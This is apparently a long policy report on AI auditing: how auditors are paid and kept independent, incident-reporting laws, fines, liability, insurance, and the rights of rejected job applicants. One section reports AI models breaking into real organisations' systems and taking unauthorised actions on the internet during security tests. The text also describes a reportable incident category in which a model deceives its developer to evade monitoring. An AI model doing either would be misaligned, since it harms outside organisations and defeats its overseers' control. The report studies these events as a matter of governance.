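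Evaluators of frontier models often charge nothing, but they depend on developers for access to the models. METR, for instance, is funded by donations, and AI companies give it free access to their models. A developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator back.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

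Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year to visit three times, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that reported false readings could lose its certification, and a plant that broke the limits could be fined or closed. But plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. The regulator did not trust the reports and barely reviewed them.

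The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private audit firms. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them followed a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
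4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

The agency also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audits wrongly reported that pollution was within the limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better firms.

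Plants under the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The researchers made the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, but they found some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped. A second experiment tested a simpler remedy, doubling government inspections from two to four a year. Preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) show that this led the regulator to cite more plants for violations but did not significantly reduce pollution.

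### From factories to AI

The CV-screening product can be audited much like a factory. An auditor can measure the gap between men's and women's pass rates, and a second auditor can run the same test CVs a week later. Enough firms already do such audits in New York that a regulator could probably assign auditors at random. The vendor would have to keep the audited version available for the repeat test, and somebody would have to act on the results. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. But New York's law sets no penalty for a bad impact ratio, so more honest audits there might change the published numbers without changing the products.

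The Gujarat system would be much harder to apply to frontier models. METR's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 was an overall judgement of risk, not a measurement. A second team could disagree in good faith, so a mismatch would not show that the first had been biased, and there would be no measure of accuracy on which to base a bonus. Random assignment also needs many auditors with similar skills. METR does not live on fees from developers but depends on them mainly for access, so paying auditors from a central pool would do little to make it more independent, and a legal right of access would do more. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

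### Who chooses and who pays

If the European Commission had assigned auditors to online platforms, X could not have replaced the firm that gave it a negative opinion. But a regulator that assigns auditors needs to know which firms understand which systems, and may choose badly. It could instead draw at random from a short list of qualified firms.

Assignment works best with a separate source of money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start. But the Forum is the developers' industry body, so developers as a group might still influence who gets the money. Anthropic has suggested government money or a pooled fund, along with a licensing system for evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*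 (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators.

For now, much of the money comes from donors. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, received nothing directly from AI developers in 2025, but 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI, the auditing institute Miles Brundage launched, has also taken donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, which is plausible, but an employee who owns shares in a developer could also lose money if an unfavorable evaluation lowers the share price.

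| Who pays | Example | Who could still put pressure on the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | EU platform audits | The company, by changing auditors |
| Donors | METR and Transluce | Donors with a stake in AI companies, and developers that control access |
| Customers | Credit ratings that investors pay for | Large customers |
| A common pool | The Gujarat experiment | Whoever manages the pool |
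| Government | The UK AI Security Institute | Ministers who set the budget |

Having customers pay would suit the hiring case, because 200 employers could split a $50,000 audit for $250 each. But each employer would benefit from the audit even if only the others paid.

### Enron and the audit regulator

Financial auditing has had the same conflict for much longer. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron had hidden huge debts and went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the next year. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Andersen to show how much an audit firm depends on its reputation. But Andersen depended on its reputation just as much when it approved Enron's accounts, so reputation is a limited safeguard.

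Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB. It sets standards, inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years, and can fine or ban them. The Act also stops audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on that company's audit in the past year.

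Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act only requires audit firms to change the lead partner on an audit every five years.

Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments kept it out. The auditors open to inspection more often reported weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and doubts about whether clients would survive. But in 46% of the audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The rates across all audits are probably lower, because the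 PCAOB picks many of the audits it reviews for their risk.

Inspectors also need to keep their plans secret. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect, which let KPMG improve its files beforehand. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In Gujarat, auditors knew that the agency would repeat one visit in five, but not which ones. An auditor that falsified five visits had about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) that none would be repeated.

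No AI auditor has an overseer like the PCAOB. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would have given part of this role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the center would have licensed auditors of frontier developers, set rules on their conflicts of interest, received their findings and suspended auditors that broke the rules.

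### Making auditors liable

Lawmakers could also let people who relied on a careless audit sue the auditor. Illinois has taken a small step towards personal responsibility by requiring the lead auditor to sign a certification of the results.

Full liability could drive auditors away from the riskiest models. Suppose a firm earns $500,000 for an audit and has a one-in-1,000 chance of carelessly missing a fault that leads to $1 billion in losses. If it had to pay for all the losses, its expected cost would be $1 million, twice its fee. It would refuse the work, charge far more or write a report too cautious to be useful. A cap on damages, or liability only for gross negligence, would avoid much of this problem while still punishing an auditor that invented test results.

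### AEF-1 and its critic

Evaluators have written some rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of 12 research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 requires that the developer under evaluation has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose conflicts that bear on the evaluation.

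The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticized these arrangements in two essays. In the first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argues that many of the Forum's members belong to the same network as the industry they evaluate. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust an evaluator with similar ties to an oil company. People involved with the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1, which became the subject of his second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

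Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1's employment question covers only whether evaluators work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, not whether they recently did or soon will. One person who worked on an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. His source is METR itself, which disclosed the job talks even though the question did not cover them. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

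Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, and if it still holds the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them but could continue as assessor. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He also objects that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access as leverage.

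The gap in the employment question would be easy to close by asking about past jobs and current job talks. Excluding everyone with such ties, however, would rule out many of the people who can test a frontier model, because they learned to do so at a developer. A sensible compromise would be to require disclosure of past jobs but remove anyone who is negotiating a new one with the company under evaluation.

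The Forum had already proposed somewhat stricter rules for evaluators who work inside companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, calls for evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs and that have no other significant business with frontier developers. It also asks companies to host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. These conditions might still allow a minority investment like Anthropic's. Developers are also free to ignore the letter.

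### Accreditation in Britain and the EU

ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, sets requirements for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on a general standard for certifiers that forbids them to advise clients on the management systems they certify. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for these certifiers. These measures may make management-system certificates more reliable, but they do not cover firms that test hiring software for bias or frontier models for dangerous abilities.

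In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British government's technology department chose to start by certifying individual AI auditors. It judged that accrediting firms or certifying their methods would be premature, because few standards exist for judging a firm and officially certifying a method might suggest a consensus that does not exist.

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium under BCS, the professional body for computing. The consortium has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills auditors need and work out what information they need from clients, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Its members include the British Standards Institution, which sells tests of algorithms and so will help define good work in its own market.

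The EU is working on a scoring system for outside evaluators of models that pose systemic risk. The AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its response to their comments in October. Evaluators would get scores for their qualifications and for their independence, including freedom from the developer's financial and managerial influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Scores could be more informative than a simple pass. The AI Office chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating such models, so some of them may later be scored under the system they commented on. That is hard to avoid in a small field, but it is a reason to publish the final criteria and the scores. The AI Office says its views may still change.

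### California's two laws and Virginia's study

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating independent verification organizations. The agency must consider each applicant's technical expertise, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also set up procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a false audit report. Every year, each designated organization must report any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

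SB 813 lets a designated organization accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The organization still has an incentive to please the company so that it will be hired again. SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a designated organization.

An earlier version of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to pay for an audit. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This is better for injured people, since a lenient auditor could otherwise have given a developer legal protection, but it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

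The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Transparency Coalition says nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering. Designation under SB 813, by contrast, is voluntary. Neither law requires the developer in the hiring case to get an audit.

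Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

None of these measures changes who chooses the auditor. Gujarat had certified auditors, limits on repeat contracts and penalties for false reports before the experiment, but 29% of audits still wrongly reported compliance.

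### How many auditors there are

Estimates of the number of AI auditors vary widely because people count different things. Trade groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". DSIT, the British technology department, counted more than 524 companies and about 12,500 workers in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, but independent auditors make up a relatively small part of that market.

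The British roadmap also found that assurance firms struggle to hire people who know enough about both AI and the law. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, because the available courses are expensive or not practical enough. No UKAS-accredited organisation issues the existing professional certificates, so employers cannot easily tell which are good.

The shortage is worst for frontier models. AVERI had raised $7.5 million at its launch and hoped for $13 million, enough for 14 staff. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several California bills that failed or lost their requirement for outside audits, and it blames the absence of rules about who may audit and by what standards. Few firms will train auditors until a law requires audits, but lawmakers hesitate to pass one while auditors are scarce.

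Illinois and the White House accord have now created some demand, but their deadlines fall on or before the date by which California must publish its criteria. Large accounting firms could fill much of the gap, as they did for the first audits of online platforms. They have the staff and decades of experience with conflict-of-interest rules, but their platform audits were weak on the algorithms.

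## Incident reports, enforcement, liability and insurance

Even a good auditor will miss some faults, and the first sign of them may be an accident. Incident reporting laws require a developer to tell a public authority about serious accidents, so that officials do not have to wait for a whistleblower or a journalist to reveal them.

### What a developer must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

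- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or changes or copies them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
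- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

All kinds except the last require actual harm. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments added this requirement to some of them and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

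The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four kinds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. Lawyers still describe New York's threshold for catastrophic risk differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) gives it as 100 people, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical. The 100-person figure probably comes from the version before the amendments.

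| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours, as in New York |
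| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk, in force | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

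All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. It includes a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the CV-screening product unlawfully marks down women, its vendor may have to report this in the EU, but none of the three American laws would require a report.

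### Models that broke into real systems

In 2026 several AI models entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force, and it did not require the developers to report these incidents.

OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require serious harm, such as an injury. The deception category comes closest to fitting, but a model that hacks its way out of a test has not necessarily deceived its developer.

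Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's subsequent review of 141,006 of its own test runs. The review began on 23 July, and staff stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day they had found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Irregular, a testing company, had supplied the environment, which had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

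Anthropic's own search missed a fourth case, a break-in from January. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR.

Government testers and journalists revealed other cases. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which AI agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover that incident or the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models.

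The EU's reporting duty is broader but unclear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may partly explain this. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm an AI *system* causes, so it is debatable whether incidents involving a model still in testing count.

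The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have helped, because those states use much the same definition as California. Even with a broader definition, the deadline would start only when the developer learned of the incident, and Anthropic did not learn of the January break-in for about seven months.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its proposed definition of such incidents covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security *and* compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face break-in, but perhaps not the hijacking of a website that held nothing confidential. In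 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The public will learn little from the reports themselves, because all three states exempt them from public records laws. Officials will publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful may reveal which company it describes. The FRONTIER bill in Congress would override the three states' reporting rules.

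### What regulators can do

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to report an incident, making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and breaking the company's own safety framework. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These laws set the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fines do not apply to them.

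In the EU, a developer of general-purpose models or the vendor of a high-risk hiring product can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

European regulators can also intervene directly. A national authority can demand a vendor's documentation and data, and can ask for source code if other ways of checking the product have failed. It can order the vendor to correct the product, withdraw it from sale or recall it. It can do this even when a product complies with the AI Act, if the product endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so passing a conformity assessment does not protect a vendor from a recall. The European Commission has had similar powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can test a model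 itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

SB 53 gives California no comparable power to inspect a developer or stop a model. Illinois goes slightly further by barring large developers from developing or operating a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement. However, the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, and the Illinois Act entitles officials only to a redacted copy of the yearly audit report. New York may end up with the most detailed rules of the three, since its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write them.

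Some of the clearest American enforcement so far has relied on older laws. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law. The agency said the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered the problem by applying twice with different birth dates. Later that year the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The ban probably mattered more than a small fine would have, because it stopped the practice.

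Regulators need skilled staff to use these powers. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handled research funding and industrial policy. California and Illinois send incident reports to agencies best known for dealing with disasters such as floods and wildfires. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, which should give the agency some money to hire specialists.

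Regulators must also compete for staff with the companies they oversee. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study by Ziosi and others, examines how California should sort and prioritise incident reports. One of its writers has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### Lawsuits along the supply chain

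Fines go to the state, so injured people who want compensation usually have to sue. None of the three state laws lets them sue for a breach of its safety rules, but all three preserve people's existing rights under other laws. IRMI, which publishes guides to insurance and risk, notes that New York's law also lets developers argue that someone else caused the harm.

In a negligence case, the injured party must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the damage. Suppose a developer hires a testing firm, each assumes the other has disconnected the test environment from the internet, and the model being tested breaks into a small company's systems. The small company could argue that a careful developer would have checked the connection and watched the test. The developer could reply that the testing firm had promised a sealed environment.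 Many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could defeat the case if the break-in damaged no property.

If both defendants are liable, the court may have to divide the loss. Suppose the company lost $2 million and the court finds the developer 70% at fault and the testing firm 30%. Under joint and several liability, the company can collect the full $2 million from the developer, which can then claim $600,000 from the testing firm, known as contribution. If the testing firm is bankrupt and can't pay, the developer bears that loss. But many American states limit each defendant's liability to its own share in at least some cases, and the company would then recover only $1.4 million if the testing firm were bankrupt.

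Joint liability suits AI supply chains because the injured party does not have to pursue every supplier. It can be harsh on a large company that was only slightly at fault, but that company is usually better able than the injured party to investigate its suppliers, and it can demand indemnities from them in advance.

Under product liability, an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a teenager had used before his suicide. The ruling came early in the case, which the parties later settled, and it does not bind other courts.

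### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that its updates introduce. Makers of defective components and companies that substantially modify a product can also be liable. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any of them.

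The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Suppose a patient is harmed because software in a hospital monitor failed to raise an alarm. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption in either case.

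An audit report that lists a known fault could become evidence against the company that commissioned it. This gives companies a reason to fix what auditors find, but also to want vague reports.

The Directive will not help the rejected job applicant, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not discrimination or lost income from a job she never got. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company hacked by a model cannot.

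In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that could have helped her. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm and, in some cases, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Critics objected that it overlapped with other laws and would add to companies' costs. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The applicant must rely on national law and existing EU rules against discrimination, which ease her burden of proof but do not guarantee access to the vendor's records.

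### Should a clean audit protect a company in court?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from liability if they have taken specified steps. California's SB 813 included a limited safe harbour, a presumption that certified developers had taken reasonable care, but legislators removed it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, went much further. Under the bill, a developer that published and followed a safety protocol, and published a transparency report, would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A merely careless developer could therefore be liable for smaller harms but not for critical ones. The bill would not require an outside audit, since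 the protocol only had to state whether and how the developer would use third parties.

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it would persuade companies to pay for audits that no law requires, despite the risk that an opponent will quote the audit report in court. A safe harbour also makes costs more predictable. Juries judge a company's decision knowing that an accident followed, so a company that followed the best available standards may still look careless. Small vendors could gain most, since one lawsuit might bankrupt them.

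However, a safe harbour leaves the people injured by a missed fault to bear the cost, even though they did not choose the auditor. It can also discourage precautions that the audit does not require. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing $50 million in harm, an expected cost of $500,000. An extra safeguard costing $200,000 would halve the risk, reducing the expected cost by $250,000. A developer that must pay for the harm has a reason to add the safeguard, but one with a clean audit and full protection would save $200,000 by leaving it out.

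American law on medical devices suggests a compromise in which manufacturers get strong legal protection only after a government agency has examined the product closely. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a device through the most rigorous route blocks most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. The Food and Drug Administration spent about 1,200 hours on each of these reviews. In 1996 the court had allowed claims over a device that came through a quicker route, which took about 20 hours and mainly checked whether the device was similar to one already on sale.

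AI audits do not yet justify comparable protection. In the reviews that Brundage and colleagues classify as AAL-1, auditors take most of a company's statements on trust, and no regulator approves the result. It is reasonable to treat a good audit as evidence that a company took care if the audit covered the fault that caused the harm and the company fixed what the auditor found. An audit of pay discrimination, for example, would be irrelevant to a hacking case. Lawmakers could offer more protection later if public inspectors regularly check the auditors' work.

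"Safe harbor" has other meanings in AI law. The three state laws let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal standard, but this does not protect the developer from lawsuits by injured people. Brundage and colleagues want narrow safe harbors for people who test or audit AI systems in good faith, and they warn against leaving a gap in liability.

### What insurers can demand

An insurer has a better reason than most auditors to look for faults, because it has to pay when it misses one. It can require an audit before it sells a policy, charge less for safer products, or refuse cover. In 1894 American insurers, worried about fires from electric wiring, backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers had a strong reason to seek its approval, even where no law required it.

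Insurers are still deciding which AI risks to accept. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An employer's ordinary policy may therefore not cover its AI tools, so the wording is worth checking.

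Some insurers also sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 some Lloyd's of London insurers began backing policies from the start-up Armilla that cover losses from an AI system's poor performance. Armilla assesses the system before insuring it. The AI Underwriting Company combines insurance with its own standard and outside audits. A company that writes the standard and sells the policy might set an easy test to win customers, but it would then face more claims.

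Insurance works best when accidents are independent, and many AI faults are not. Suppose an insurer gives each of 200 employers $1 million in cover for $10,000 a year, collecting $2 million in annual premiums. If all 200 use the same CV-screening product and one fault leads to full claims against all of them, the insurer owes $200 million. It can limit the total it will pay, buy reinsurance or insure customers of many different vendors. But insuring customers of different vendors may offer little protection, because so many vendors build on the same few models.

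Insurers also have no reason to prevent harms that nobody claims compensation for. If rejected applicants never learn that software lowered their scores, the employer's premium will stay low however unfair the product is. A broad safe harbour would have the same effect, because insurers have little to fear from lawsuits their customers are bound to win.

### What public buyers can demand

Governments can require audits through their contracts without passing a new law for the whole market. In the United States, cloud companies that want to sell to federal agencies generally need an independent security assessment under FedRAMP, a programme that began in 2011. The programme has been slow and expensive for small suppliers, but one assessment can serve many agencies.

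Brundage and colleagues want governments to add frontier AI audits to their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. They also want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to governments to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. Requiring explicit cover would reveal exclusions before an accident rather than during a dispute about who pays.

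A city council buying the CV-screening product could require a test on its own past applications and, like any large customer, written answers to the findings. It could withhold payment if the answers were late and cancel the contract if a fault remained. These terms would work faster than most lawsuits, and the council could enforce them without proving that anyone had been harmed. But a council that depends on the product to process thousands of applications may hesitate to cancel, so it also needs another way to screen them.

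## What users, affected people and outside researchers can do

A city council that buys the CV-screening product can withhold payment from the vendor, but a rejected applicant has no contract to enforce and does not use the system herself. Users, such as a recruiter reading scores or someone asking a chatbot for advice, work with a system directly. Independent researchers, journalists and campaigners choose to examine a system even if it has never affected them.

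| Role | What it can see | What it can demand | Whom it can move to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own inputs and the system's answers | What the contract and consumer law promise | The developer, consumer authorities, courts |
| Affected person | The decision, and a notice where the law requires one | An explanation, correction of wrong data, sometimes human review | The deployer, regulators, courts |
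| Independent investigator | Results of many test cases, and public documents | Very little, outside a few laws | The press, buyers, regulators, people who sue |

Paying users know which company to sue and what it promised them. *Man Claims Anthropic's Upgraded Subscriptions Don't Provide Advertised Access* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a proposed class action over how much use the more expensive plans allow. Other users allege injury, including a Pennsylvania woman who says long conversations with ChatGPT made her seriously ill (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). Public authorities sometimes act for users, as the Florida Attorney General did in suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety.

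### What the rejected applicant can do in Europe

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the applicant can demand an explanation if the employer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system. This right applies only if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify hiring software as high-risk start only in December 2027, so she probably cannot use this right until then.

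She may already have a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also lets her ask for a person to intervene. Those rights cover decisions that software makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the same reasoning might apply to a CV score. AlgoSoc has published an argument that Article 86 may have little practical effect given the GDPR. Article 86 should still help applicants whose CVs a recruiter did consider, because it does not require the software to have decided alone.

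Suppose the employer replies that the software scored her CV at 41, the cut-off was 60, and a three-year gap in employment lost her the most points. If she was freelancing in those years, she can point out the mistake. But to show discrimination, she would need to know that the product passes 40% of men and 30% of women, which the reply leaves out. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which an explanation limited to one CV often won't do. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything against the employer.

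Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the national market surveillance authority. A trade union could collect rejections from 500 job applicants and file one complaint that would show a pattern no single applicant could see. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation. Under the GDPR, by contrast, complainants can take a data protection authority to court if it gives them no news of their complaint within three months.

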